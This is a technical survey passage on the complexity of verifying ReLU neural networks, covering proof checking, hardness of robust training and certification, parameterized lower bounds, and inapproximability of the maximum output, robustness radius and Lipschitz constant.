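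Checking a proof can also take longer than finding it. On the CORA networks, finding the original proofs took 1,278 seconds and checking them took 1,633. Checking time also depends on how detailed the proof is, as Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) found in *PICID* when they compared two other verifiers. PICID, which extends Marabou, writes out its steps in a standard proof format. NeuralSAT is faster and solves more queries, but its proofs are less detailed, so its checker has to call an optimisation solver repeatedly to fill in the missing details. On the safe ACAS Xu queries that all the tools solved, NeuralSAT took an average of 49 seconds to reach its answer and 731 seconds to check it, while PICID took an average of 226 seconds to reach its answer and 114 seconds to check it.

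The checks also caught real errors. On the Cersyve networks, an independent checker using exact arithmetic rejected two of PICID's proofs. In another case, PICID answered "safe" where Marabou reported a violating input, and a gap in PICID's proof showed where the mistake might be. More than 99 per cent of PICID's proofs passed, but the proofs do not cover the step in which PICID simplifies the network before searching, so an error there would go unnoticed.

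*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that when a verifier produces a proof, users need to trust the proof checker instead of the verifier, and the checker is a far smaller program. The checker built into the verifier Marabou is written in C++ and has rounding problems of its own. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new checker comes with a formal proof of the mathematics behind it, including Farkas' lemma, but it lacks some basic optimisations and so far works only for small networks.

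### When proof trees have to be exponentially large

The size of a Marabou proof depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of units. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, hope to shorten proofs by verifying a smaller network and then proving that its possible outputs include those of the original. They have not yet measured the savings. For some networks, though, no choice of splits on the units keeps the tree small. Take an odd number n of inputs, each between −1 and 1, and let

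y(t) = |t₁| + … + |tₙ| − |t₁ + … + tₙ|

Each absolute value needs two ReLUs, because |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t), so the network has 2n + 2 ReLUs in one hidden layer. The property, y < n, holds because y = n would require every input to be 1 or −1 and their sum to be zero, and an odd number of such terms cannot add up to zero.

A proof tree cannot use this argument. Until the tree fixes the sign of tᵢ, even the tightest linear bounds on its two ReLUs allow |tᵢ| to count as 1, whatever tᵢ is. Suppose a leaf fixes at most half of the inputs as positive and at most half as negative. If the positive inputs are set to 1, the negative ones to −1, and the others to values that make the total zero, the linear constraints allow y = n, so no Farkas multipliers can close the leaf. Every leaf must therefore give the same sign to more than half of the inputs. This takes at least (n + 1)/2 splits, so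 the tree has at least 2^((n+1)/2) leaves. For n = 301, that is about 3 × 10⁴⁵ leaves for a network with 604 ReLUs. Tightening the input bounds along the way reduces the minimum number of splits by at most one.

Similar bounds exist for integer programs, which are optimisation problems whose variables must be whole numbers and whose solvers build the same kind of tree. *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Dey, Dubey and Molinaro, 2021) describes earlier examples by Jeroslow and Chvátal in which every tree that splits on one variable at a time is exponentially large, while a tree that can split on combinations of variables stays small. The paper's own bounds also cover the more powerful trees, which may split on any combination of the variables with whole-number coefficients, with the value at most k in one case and at least k + 1 in the other.

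One example is an n-dimensional cube with sides from 0 to 1 and a slice cut off at each of its 2ⁿ corners. The slices remove the corners but leave the midpoint between any two of them. The remaining shape contains no whole-number point, and a tree that proves this needs at least 2ⁿ leaves. Each corner satisfies the conditions along some branch of the tree, so with fewer than 2ⁿ leaves, two corners would reach the same leaf. The midpoint between them would satisfy the same conditions and also lie in the sliced cube, so that leaf would not be empty and the proof would fail.

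Dey and colleagues show that trees for this problem stay exponentially large, with high probability, when random noise changes the coefficients, so the result does not depend on finely tuned values. They also prove exponential lower bounds on tree size for certain packing, covering and travelling-salesman problems. Dey and Shah (2021) prove an exponential lower bound for a production-planning problem in *Lower bound on size of branch-and-bound trees for solving lot-sizing problem*.

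None of these integer programs is a trained network. The sliced cube also takes 2ⁿ inequalities to describe, so its tree is not exponentially larger than the problem itself. Other work that Dey and colleagues cite implies exponential bounds for some problems with short descriptions, provided that the coefficients in the splits do not grow too fast. All of these bounds apply to one proof format. The odd-number argument above proves in one sentence what the tree needs 10⁴⁵ leaves to prove, and only NP ≠ coNP would rule out short proofs in every format.

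### Choosing weights that make a network robust

The network has been fixed so far, but Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, also consider someone who is still choosing its weights. They too find that attacking a fixed ReLU classifier (finding an input within distance ε of a given x that receives a different label) is NP-complete. They assume every input has a fixed number of digits, which avoids the question of how long a violating input can be.

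The defender's problem is to decide, given an input x, a distance ε, a network design and a rule for which parameter values are allowed, whether some allowed parameters θ make the classifier robust at x. Robust here means that every x′ within ε of x gets the same label as x.

A problem is in the class Σ₂ᵖ if the answer is "yes" exactly when there exists a short u such that, for all short v, a polynomial-time check of u and v succeeds. Σ₂ᵖ contains both NP, which uses only "there exists", and coNP, which uses only "for all". Marro and Lombardi prove that the defender's problem of finding robust parameters is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even for a single input x. Most theorists expect Σ₂ᵖ to be strictly larger than NP. If it is, the defender's problem is harder in the worst case than attacking a finished classifier.

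To illustrate, let the last unit in the running example instead be d = max(0, 3x − 2 − 3θ), where the parameter θ is 0 or 1. With θ = 0, this is the network for "X and not X", and y stays below 1/2. With θ = 1, d is always zero, which leaves the network for "X", and y reaches 1/2 at x = 1. The defender should therefore choose θ = 0.

In the general proof, the parameters represent one group of variables in a formula and the inputs represent another. The classifier gives its second label exactly when the formula is true, except at the centre of the region, where it always gives the first. A robust setting of the parameters exists exactly when some assignment to the first group makes the formula false for every assignment to the second, and deciding this is a known Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. With 150 variables in each group, a defender who tried every setting would face 2¹⁵⁰ certification problems.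 Confirming that even one given setting works would mean solving one of them.

The rule about allowed parameters is essential. Without it, the defender could set every weight to zero, and the classifier would give the same label everywhere. Marro and Lombardi do not require the classifier to be accurate, and their reduction excludes the trivial solution by allowing only the values 0 and 1 for certain parameters. (The theorem as printed says that robustness must follow if the parameters are allowed, which any forbidden setting would satisfy. The proof requires the parameters to be both allowed and robust.)

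Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why researchers have so often broken new defences, such as defensive distillation and MagNet. It may, but their theorem does not establish this. They state that their results are worst-case, and that they chose the networks in their proofs without regard to how likely training is to produce them. Results about typical networks would need assumptions about the training data and are very difficult to prove. The problem is easy for some restricted classes of classifier. For classifiers that compare a degree-two polynomial with a threshold, Marro and Lombardi cite a polynomial-time algorithm by Awasthi and colleagues that either proves robustness or finds a violating input.

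### Checking each input as it arrives

The asymmetry reverses if the defender checks inputs while the system is running. Marro and Lombardi demonstrate this with a method called Counter-Attack. For each input, the system searches for another input within distance ε that has a different label. If it finds one, it flags the original input and passes it to a person or a slower model.

Suppose an attacker starts from x and submits an altered version x′ with a different label. If x′ is within ε of x, an exact search around x′ can find x, so it always flags the attack. To avoid this, the attacker has to search within some larger distance ε′ for an x′ with the wrong label whose neighbours within ε all share that label. This question again has the form "does there exist an x′ such that, for all x″ near it, …", and Marro and Lombardi prove that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, whereas the defender only has to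 solve the ordinary attack problem.

The protection requires an exact search for every input, which takes a lot of computation, and the system will also flag harmless inputs that lie near a boundary between labels. Marro and Lombardi add that the attacker's task is probably easy in practice when ε′ is much larger than ε. A heuristic search takes less computation, but failing to find an attack does not prove robustness. On small image classifiers with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, a pool of seven heuristic attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest differently labelled image by 2 to 5 per cent on average.

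### When failures are hard to confirm too

For some properties, even a failure has no obvious short certificate. Sirri (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Soundness Verification for Neural Networks*, studies networks trained to solve 3SAT. Such a network is unlikely to be right about every formula, so Sirri asks for less. The network may reject formulas that have a satisfying assignment, but it must never accept one that has none. (Sirri calls this soundness, here a property of the network and not of a verifier.)

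The requirement is that for every formula the network accepts, there exists a satisfying assignment. This reverses the order of the quantifiers to "for all" and then "exists", which is the form of problems in the class Π₂ᵖ. Sirri proves that checking the requirement is Π₂ᵖ-complete and conjectures that the same holds for networks trained on other NP-complete problems.

A violating input in this case is an unsatisfiable formula that the network accepts. Running the network confirms that it accepts the formula, but certifying the failure also requires a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, and there may be no short one. If such failures always had short certificates, Π₂ᵖ would equal coNP, which most theorists think is false.

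## Does certification become easy for shallow, narrow or low-dimensional networks?

Certification takes polynomial time if both the depth and the number of inputs are limited. Limiting only the depth is not enough unless P = NP, because certification is already coNP-complete for networks with one hidden layer. The networks used to prove this have an input for every variable of the formula and even more hidden units. Limiting the number of inputs and the width, but not the depth, is also not enough unless P = NP.

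### Counting the linear pieces

Three hidden units have eight activation patterns, but with two inputs they divide the plane into at most seven linear pieces. Each unit switches between active and inactive along a line, and three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions. With n units and d inputs, the lines become hyperplanes, and the number of regions is at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

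where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n units. For a constant d, this grows like nᵈ.

On each region, the weighted sums of the next layer are again linear functions of the input, so the next layer's n units cut each region in the same way. A network with ℓ layers, counting the output layer, has ℓ − 1 hidden layers and therefore at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that lists these pieces. The algorithm stores each region's inequalities and the linear function that the network computes there. At each layer, it cuts every region and uses linear programming to discard the empty parts. Finally, it checks the property by solving one linear program per output condition on each region.

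The table gives the upper bounds for hidden layers of 50 units.

| Inputs | One hidden layer | Six hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | 1,276 | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | 2,369,936 | 1.8 × 10³⁸ |
| 50 or more | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ |

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers. The bound limits them to 1.8 × 10³⁸ pieces, which is far below 2³⁰⁰ but still far too many to enumerate. The number to check can be much smaller, because a property covers only part of the input space and a trained network may have fewer pieces than the bound allows. For a small image of 28 × 28 pixels, d is 784, and the bound for these layer sizes is no better than counting every activation pattern.

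### Can the number of inputs leave the exponent?

For constant ℓ and d, n^((ℓ−1)d) is a polynomial in n, but its degree for an ACAS Xu network is 30. A better algorithm would move d out of the exponent of n and into a separate factor. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·Nᶜ, where N is the input length, f is any function of k, and c does not depend on k. For example, with N = 1,000 and k = 10, 2ᵏ·N² is about 10⁹, while Nᵏ is 10³⁰.

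FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems. The W-hierarchy is a chain of larger classes, W[1], W[2] and so on, each of which contains the one before. These classes are defined using the problem of deciding whether a logical circuit of constant depth outputs "true" on some input with exactly k ones. For W[t], no path through the circuit may pass through more than t gates that have three or more inputs. Most theorists believe that all these classes, including FPT, differ. If so, no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable. Hardness for a higher class is stronger evidence that a problem is not fixed-parameter tractable.

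The reduction from 3SAT cannot settle whether certification is fixed-parameter tractable in d, because its networks have as many inputs as the formula has variables. Froese and colleagues instead reduced from a graph problem, which let them keep the number of inputs small.

### From cliques to networks

In the multicoloured clique problem, each node of a graph has one of k colours. The question is whether the graph contains k nodes, one of each colour, with an edge between every two of them. This problem is W[1]-hard for the parameter k. Froese and colleagues translate it into a network with one hidden layer and one input per colour, so the number of inputs doesn't depend on the number of nodes in the graph.

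They give every node a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. An input selects a node when it equals that node's number. Suppose the red nodes have the numbers 1 and 2, the blue nodes 4 and 8, and the only green node 13. The network's output is the sum of six terms, each between 0 and 1:

- For each colour, a function of that colour's input that is zero except for a narrow spike of height 1 at each node's number.
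- For each pair of colours, a function of the sum of their two inputs, with a spike of height 1 at the sum for each edge between those colours.

A spike at a takes three ReLUs:

ReLU(8(x − a) + 1) − 2·ReLU(8(x − a)) + ReLU(8(x − a) − 1)

This spike extends 1/8 to each side of a, and the spikes for edges extend 1/4.

If the graph has the edges 1–4, 1–13 and 4–13, the input (1, 4, 13) hits all six spikes and the output is 6. If the edge 4–13 is replaced with 8–13, the same input gives 5, because the blue and green inputs add up to 17 and no edge has that sum any more. The graph no longer contains a multicoloured clique, and no input gives more than 5.

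If the output exceeds 5 somewhere, all six terms are positive there. Each input then lies within 1/8 of some node's number, and each sum of two inputs lies within 1/4 of the sum of the two selected numbers. Edge spikes are centred on whole numbers and extend only 1/4 to each side, so the positive edge term must come from the spike at that sum. No other pair of nodes has that sum, so the graph has an edge between the two selected nodes. The same holds for all three pairs, so the selected nodes form a clique.

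In general, the output is at most k + k(k−1)/2 − 1 on every input exactly when the graph has no multicoloured clique. An algorithm that certified one-hidden-layer networks in time f(d)·Nᶜ would therefore solve the clique problem in time f(k)·Nᶜ, up to a change of constants. This makes finding a violating input W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, which answers a question that several of the same researchers posed as open in 2025. The example network has 24 ReLUs, each depending on at most two inputs, and its weights stay small as the graph grows, so requiring sparse connections and moderate weights does not remove the hardness.

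For every constant ℓ of at least 2, Froese and colleagues prove that finding a violating input in an ℓ-layer network is W[ℓ−1]-hard when parameterized by the number of inputs, so the lower bound rises in the W-hierarchy with each added layer. For networks with two or more hidden layers, the proof uses the k inputs to encode which k variables of a formula are true. The first hidden layer decodes the inputs with spikes, and each later layer evaluates one level of "and" or "or" in the formula. Whether the problem is also contained in W[ℓ−1] is open, even for one hidden layer.

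### The same problem in geometry

The one-hidden-layer case is equivalent to asking whether one zonotope lies inside another. A zonotope is a shape made by adding line segments together. For example, the segments from the origin to (1, 0) and to (0, 1) add up to the unit square. Researchers in robotics and control often need to answer the same question.

Take a network with one hidden layer and no biases, scaled so that each ReLU enters the output with weight +1 or −1. Each unit's input weights form a vector, and the segment from the origin to this vector belongs to a zonotope Z⁺ or Z⁻, according to the sign. The network's output is at most zero everywhere exactly when Z⁺ lies inside Z⁻. For instance, the network

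ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

compares the segment from the origin to (1, 1) with the unit square. The segment lies inside the square, so the output is never positive. If the first unit becomes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), the segment ends at (2, 1), outside the square, and the input (1, 0) gives 2 − 1 − 0 = 1.

This works because the sum of the positive units at x is how far Z⁺ extends in the direction x, and likewise for the negative units and Z⁻. If some point of Z⁺ lies outside Z⁻, a hyperplane separates that point from Z⁻, and the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane is a violating input. Froese and colleagues remove the biases from their clique network by adding one input, so deciding whether one zonotope is not contained in another is W[1]-hard in the dimension.

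### Is enumeration the best possible algorithm?

W[1]-hardness excludes a running time of f(d)·Nᶜ, but not one such as N^√d, which would be much faster than Nᵈ. To exclude this too, Froese and colleagues relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n), where the exponent grows more slowly than n. An equivalent version uses the number of clauses, m, instead of the number of variables.

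A standard argument connects the hypothesis to cliques. Divide the m clauses into k groups and give each group a colour. Make a node for each way of satisfying every clause in a group, and draw an edge between two nodes of different colours if they agree on the variables they share. A clique with one node of each colour then gives a satisfying assignment. A clause with three different variables has seven satisfying settings, so each colour has at most 7^(m/k) nodes. If certification took time N^√d, 3SAT would take roughly 7^(m/√k) steps, and letting k grow slowly with m would make this 2^o(m). Under the hypothesis, the exponent must therefore grow in proportion to d, as it does for enumeration. Froese and colleagues concluded that enumeration was essentially optimal, but left open whether the exponent could be reduced by a constant factor.

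They last revised their paper on 3 September 2026, and the hypothesis was refuted the following month. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic independently announced algorithms that count a formula's satisfying assignments in time 2^o(n) for any fixed clause length. These algorithms refute the ETH and its stronger version, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis.

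Earlier, in October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted two hypotheses about problems already known to be in P, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. 3SUM asks whether three of n given numbers add up to zero, and APSP asks for the shortest distances between all pairs of points in a network. Using an algorithm that Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered, they lowered the running-time exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995, respectively. For a million numbers, n²/n^1.9992 is about 1.01. They list satisfiability among the problems that their method does not speed up, so this result alone does not refute the ETH.

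Neither development affects the conjecture that P ≠ NP. A running time such as 2^(n/log n) is 2^o(n) but still grows faster than every polynomial. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes the new satisfiability algorithms as only slightly subexponential. The NP-completeness and coNP-completeness results therefore still hold.

The claim that enumeration is optimal has lost its support, but this does not disprove it. Similarly, *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) says that the 3SUM reductions remain correct but no longer count as evidence that a problem is hard. The reduction here runs from 3SAT to certification, so a faster 3SAT algorithm does not by itself give a faster certifier. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the speed-up carries over to problems that translate into 3SAT with little growth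 in the number of variables. An obvious translation of a ReLU network needs variables for the binary digits of every weighted sum, which may cancel such a small speed-up.

The assumption FPT ≠ W[1] has not been refuted, but it has less support than before. It used to follow from the ETH, because a fixed-parameter algorithm for cliques would also solve 3SAT in time 2^o(m). A 2^o(m)-time algorithm for 3SAT now exists, so FPT ≠ W[1] must be assumed separately. *Precedence Constraint Scheduling on a Fixed Number of Machines* (2026) reports that other new algorithms contradict the k-Clique hypothesis too. That hypothesis concerns the constant that multiplies k in the exponent, and a smaller constant would not make the clique problem fixed-parameter tractable.

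Brunner and colleagues propose a replacement, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. They prove it equivalent to Weak ETH, the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. Weak ETH still implies that no algorithm certifies every network with r ReLUs in time 2^(r^0.99), because the one-hidden-layer reduction from 3SAT produces 2n + m ReLUs.

### One input and many layers

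With one input, a network is a function on a line, and one hidden layer of n units gives at most n + 1 pieces. Depth changes this. The function

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second. Applying T to its own output gives two such peaks, and each further application doubles the number. Ten layers with two ReLUs each produce 1,024 linear pieces.

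Froese and colleagues use deep networks to prove that finding a violating input is NP-hard even when the network has a single input. That input encodes which k variables of a formula are true, with each base-n digit naming one variable. Each of the first k hidden layers extracts one digit, and the remaining layers evaluate the formula. Unless P = NP, no algorithm for one-input networks runs in time polynomial in the depth. They also prove that this one-input problem is W[t]-hard for every t when parameterized by the number of layers.

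### Storing an assignment in one number

The layers that extract a base-n digit need many units. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, asked how narrow a network can be before certification becomes easy. Width here means the number of units in each hidden layer. Their networks have one input, which stores a whole assignment as digits in base 4, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment that satisfied the example formula in the earlier sections had X₂ and X₃ true and X₁ and X₄ false. Its digits are 3, 1, 1, 3, so the input is

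3/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + 3/256 = 215/256

Using only the digits 1 and 3 in base 4 lets a ReLU network, which computes only continuous functions, read the first digit of x. Numbers whose first digit is 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those whose first digit is 3 lie between 3/4 and 1, so a continuous function can give the first digit, a, by equalling 1 up to x = 1/2, rising steadily to 3 at x = 3/4 and staying there. Binary digits would not work, because the first one jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2. Computing 4x − a removes the first digit and moves the others one place forward, which turns 215/256 into 23/64, with the digits 1, 1, 3. The network then appends a as the last digit, so after going through all n digits it has the original number again and can start on the next clause.

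A second number, p, starts at 0 and records the clauses that fail. At the start of each clause, the network replaces p by 3/4 + p/4, and at the first digit that satisfies the clause it subtracts 3/4. For the assignment with only X₁ and X₃ true, which fails the second of the three clauses, p is 0 after the first clause, 3/4 after the second and 3/16 after the third. The final p is zero exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause. The network needs one unit to carry a stored number and two for the current calculation, so its width is 3. Its depth grows in proportion to mn.

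This proves NP-completeness at width 3 only if the input must be one of the 2ⁿ valid encodings. A verification question normally covers a whole interval, which also contains numbers with the digits 0 and 2. Bournez and colleagues add a test that detects these inputs. They can't correct the inputs instead, because a continuous function that maps the whole interval to valid encodings must be constant. Each round of the test removes a first digit of 1 or 3 as before, but outputs 1 if the first digit is 0 or 2, and that 1 stays 1 in every later round. After n rounds, the result is zero only at the valid encodings.

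This test also jumps, at x = 1/4 and x = 3/4, so the network replaces each jump with a very steep slope. The slopes let through some invalid inputs, all extremely close to a shorter encoding. More layers fill in the missing digits, so the clause check runs on almost exactly a valid assignment. For four variables and three clauses, the slopes are 4⁻⁴⁶ wide, about 2 × 10⁻²⁸, but writing down such a number takes only about a hundred bits. The network must carry the test result alongside the clause check, which brings the width to 4. Its final output is zero for some input between 0 and 1 if the formula is satisfiable, and at least 1/2 everywhere if it is not.

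| Width | Only the 2ⁿ valid encodings | Every number from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | NP-complete | open |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Certification is easy at width 1 because each layer applies a monotone function to a single number, so a network with L hidden layers has at most 2L + 2 pieces. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove that certification is NP-complete at width 4 for networks with four inputs and convex input regions such as boxes. They conclude that the difficulty of certification grows with depth and not with width.

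The one-input results depend heavily on exact arithmetic. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about 12 base-4 digits, and only about a billion such numbers lie between 0 and 1, so a tester could try them all. The clique reduction is much less sensitive to precision. The numbers it assigns to nodes grow at most as the cube of the number of nodes, so a graph with 1,000 nodes needs numbers of roughly 30 bits.

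### Restrictions that do help

Some questions about networks with one hidden layer are easier than certification. A network is injective if no two inputs give the same output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* gives an algorithm that decides injectivity for one hidden layer in time (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial, where d is the number of inputs, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d. For five inputs, the first factor is 7,776. Froese and colleagues show that a second hidden layer makes it W[1]-hard to decide whether a network is not injective.

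Deciding whether a network outputs zero on every input takes polynomial time with one hidden layer but is hard with two. An engineer can therefore check quickly whether two one-hidden-layer networks agree everywhere, because their difference is also a one-hidden-layer network.

Input-convex networks are easier to certify at any depth. All their weights after the first layer are non-negative, which makes the output a convex function of the input. Proving that the output stays above a limit therefore takes one linear program. Proving that it stays below a limit on a box with d inputs takes up to 2ᵈ evaluations (32 for five inputs), because a convex function reaches its maximum over a box at a corner. Froese and colleagues find a similar difference for computing the steepest slope of such a network, which takes polynomial time or an extra factor of 2ᵈ depending on how one measures distance.

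These shortcuts do not extend to local robustness, which compares the scores of two labels, because the difference between two convex functions need not be convex. Every one-hidden-layer network is the difference of two input-convex networks, one made of the units with positive output weights and the other of the units with negative ones. A classifier that uses these two networks as its scores is therefore as hard to certify as the original network.

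## Is it easier to certify approximately, or after adding noise to the weights?

The hardness proofs so far concern exact answers about networks whose weights were chosen to encode a formula or a graph. An engineer might accept an approximate answer, and training does not choose weights that way. In the worst case, though, certification remains hard even if the verifier may be slightly wrong or the weights are changed by small random amounts. The main quantities are NP-hard to approximate, in several cases within any factor, and some hard networks stay hard after random noise has changed every weight.

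### What a verifier could approximate

A property such as "the output stays below 1/2" depends on the largest output on the region, so a good estimate of this maximum settles every case that is not too close. The robustness radius at an input x is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different answer. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change,

L = sup |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖

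where the supremum (least upper bound) runs over all pairs of different inputs. For a ReLU network with one output, L is the steepest slope of any linear piece. An upper bound on L also gives a lower bound on the radius, because an output that is m below its limit at x cannot reach the limit within a distance of m/L.

The network for the formula "X" from the earlier sections shows all three:

y(x) = max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − max(0, 1 − 3x)

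Its largest output between 0 and 1 is 1/2, at x = 1. From x = 1/2, where y = 0, the nearest violation of "y stays below 1/2" is x = 1, so the radius is 1/2. The slopes of the three pieces are 2, −1 and 1, so L = 2, which guarantees only that no violation lies within 1/4 of the starting point, half the true radius.

An algorithm approximates a quantity within a factor α if its estimate always lies between the true value divided by α and the true value. A sound certifier needs a lower bound on the radius but upper bounds on the maximum and the Lipschitz constant. The direction of the bound doesn't affect the hardness, because multiplying the estimate by α turns a lower bound into an upper bound, and dividing by α reverses this.

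### The maximum output

Some NP-hard problems are easy to approximate. In the maximum cut problem, the task is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, describes a network for this problem with two ReLUs per edge:

g(x) = Σ [ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)], summed over all edges between nodes i and j

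Each term equals |xᵢ − xⱼ|. Since g is convex in each coordinate, it reaches its maximum over the box [0, 1]ⁿ at a corner, where its value is the number of edges between nodes with value 0 and nodes with value 1. Finding the maximum is NP-hard, but a simple algorithm always gets at least half of it. The algorithm goes through the nodes one at a time and gives each the value, 0 or 1, that separates it from more of its already assigned neighbours, which cuts at least half of all edges.

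This guarantee fails when the output bias changes. Subtracting k − 1 from the output makes the maximum at least 1 if some division cuts at least k edges, and at most 0 if none does. An algorithm that approximated this new maximum within a factor of a million would give a positive estimate only in the first case, so it would solve the maximum cut problem exactly.

Froese and colleagues use the same shift to prove that the maximum is NP-hard to approximate within any multiplicative factor, even with one hidden layer. In their clique example, the largest output was 6 if the graph contained a multicoloured clique and at most 5 otherwise. Subtracting 5 changes these values to 1 and at most 0. The shift adds no inputs, so the approximation problem is also W-hard in the number of inputs.

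Both arguments rely on a gap, a range of values that the maximum never takes. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) state the general principle in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*. In a c-gap problem, the true value is either at least k or below k/c, and the task is to decide which. An algorithm that approximates the value within a factor c solves this problem by checking whether its estimate is at least k/c, so if the gap problem is hard, approximation is hard too. A proof that exact computation is hard therefore also shows that approximation is hard if the reduction separates the values of its "yes" and "no" instances by at least a factor of c.

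Shifting the bias does not affect additive error, the difference between the estimate and the true value. The one-hidden-layer network for 3SAT has a maximum of n/2 for satisfiable formulas and at most n/2 − 1/3 for the others, so estimating the maximum to within less than 1/6 is NP-hard. But an error of 1/6 is tiny compared with the maximum, which is close to 150 for 300 variables. The deep width-4 network in the previous section has a much larger relative gap. Its output is either zero somewhere or at least 1/2 everywhere, so an estimate with an error below 1/4 separates the two cases. Bournez and colleagues prove that, for width-4 networks with outputs between 0 and 1, approximating the worst-case output to within any fixed error below 1/4 is NP-hard.

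They also consider a verifier with a tolerance δ. It must answer correctly if some output is within δ of the forbidden set or if every output is more than 2δ away. It may answer either way in between. This problem is still NP-complete for networks of width 6.

### The robustness radius

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved the first result of this kind for the radius, measured in the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the changes to all coordinates. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the radius of every network within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. They also give the factor as 0.99 ln n, or about 9 for 10,000 neurons.

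Their proof starts from the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of given sets that together contain every element. Take the elements 1 to 4 and the sets A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {3, 4}. The smallest cover consists of A and C. The network has one input per set, and with d sets it computes for each input u

t(u) = max(0, u − 1 + 1/d) − max(0, 1/d − u)

For inputs between 0 and 1, t is positive only if u is above 1 − 1/d, which is 2/3 here. For each element, the network takes the largest t among the sets that contain it, and it outputs the smallest of these values. The output is therefore positive exactly when the sets with inputs above 2/3 cover every element. The output is −1/3 at the starting point (0, 0, 0) and 1/3 at (1, 0, 1). Making it positive requires raising two inputs above 2/3, so the radius is 4/3. In general, the radius is (1 − 1/d) times the size of the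 smallest cover, so an algorithm that approximates the radius also approximates set cover. Approximating set cover within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln N is NP-hard, where N is the number of elements.

Weng and colleagues count each maximum or minimum of several numbers as one neuron. Building these operations from ReLUs takes more units, which may change the constant in front of the logarithm but not the logarithmic growth. The choice of norm matters more, because in the maximum norm, changing every input by some amount is no larger a perturbation than changing one input by that amount. The radius of this network in that norm is therefore 1 − 1/d, whatever the size of the smallest cover.

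Set cover could not have given a much larger factor, because a greedy algorithm that keeps adding the set with the most uncovered elements already comes within about ln N of the smallest cover. The 3SAT network gives a stronger bound, which also holds in the maximum norm. Suppose we clip every input to the range from 0 to 1, which takes two ReLUs per input, and subtract n/2 − 1/6 from the output. If the formula is satisfiable, the output becomes positive within a distance of 1/2 from the centre of the box. Otherwise it is negative everywhere. If we then add the term ReLU(x₁ − 1,000,000), the output becomes positive somewhere for every formula, but for an unsatisfiable one only at a distance of almost a million. Approximating the radius within a factor of a million is therefore NP-hard, as it is for any other factor short enough to write down.

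Unless P = NP, every fast certifier must then underestimate the radius by an enormous factor on some networks, though not necessarily on the networks people care about. On small digit classifiers, Weng and colleagues found that the exact radii computed by Reluplex were two to three times their own fast lower bounds.

### The Lipschitz constant

Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. They saw this as a reason to look for good approximations, particularly upper bounds. Jordan and Dimakis then showed that approximation is hard too, by a reduction from maximum independent set, the problem of finding the largest set of nodes in a graph with no edge between any two of them.

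Their network has one input per node and first clips each input to the range from −1 to 1. The next layer has one ReLU per node, which is active only if that node's input is close to 1 and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to −1. Two neighbouring nodes cannot both meet this condition, so the nodes with active ReLUs form an independent set. The output is the sum of the ReLU values, each divided by one more than its node's number of neighbours.

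In a graph where A is joined to B and B to C, the largest independent set is {A, C}. Near the input (1, −1, 1), just inside the clipping range, the units for A and C are active. Each contributes a slope of 1/2 for its own input and −1/2 for B's, so the slopes for the three inputs are 1/2, −1 and 1/2. In the maximum norm, the steepness of a linear piece is the sum of the absolute values of its slopes, which is 2 here. Every active unit adds exactly 1 to this sum, because the contributions to each slope have the same sign and don't cancel. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the size of the largest independent set.

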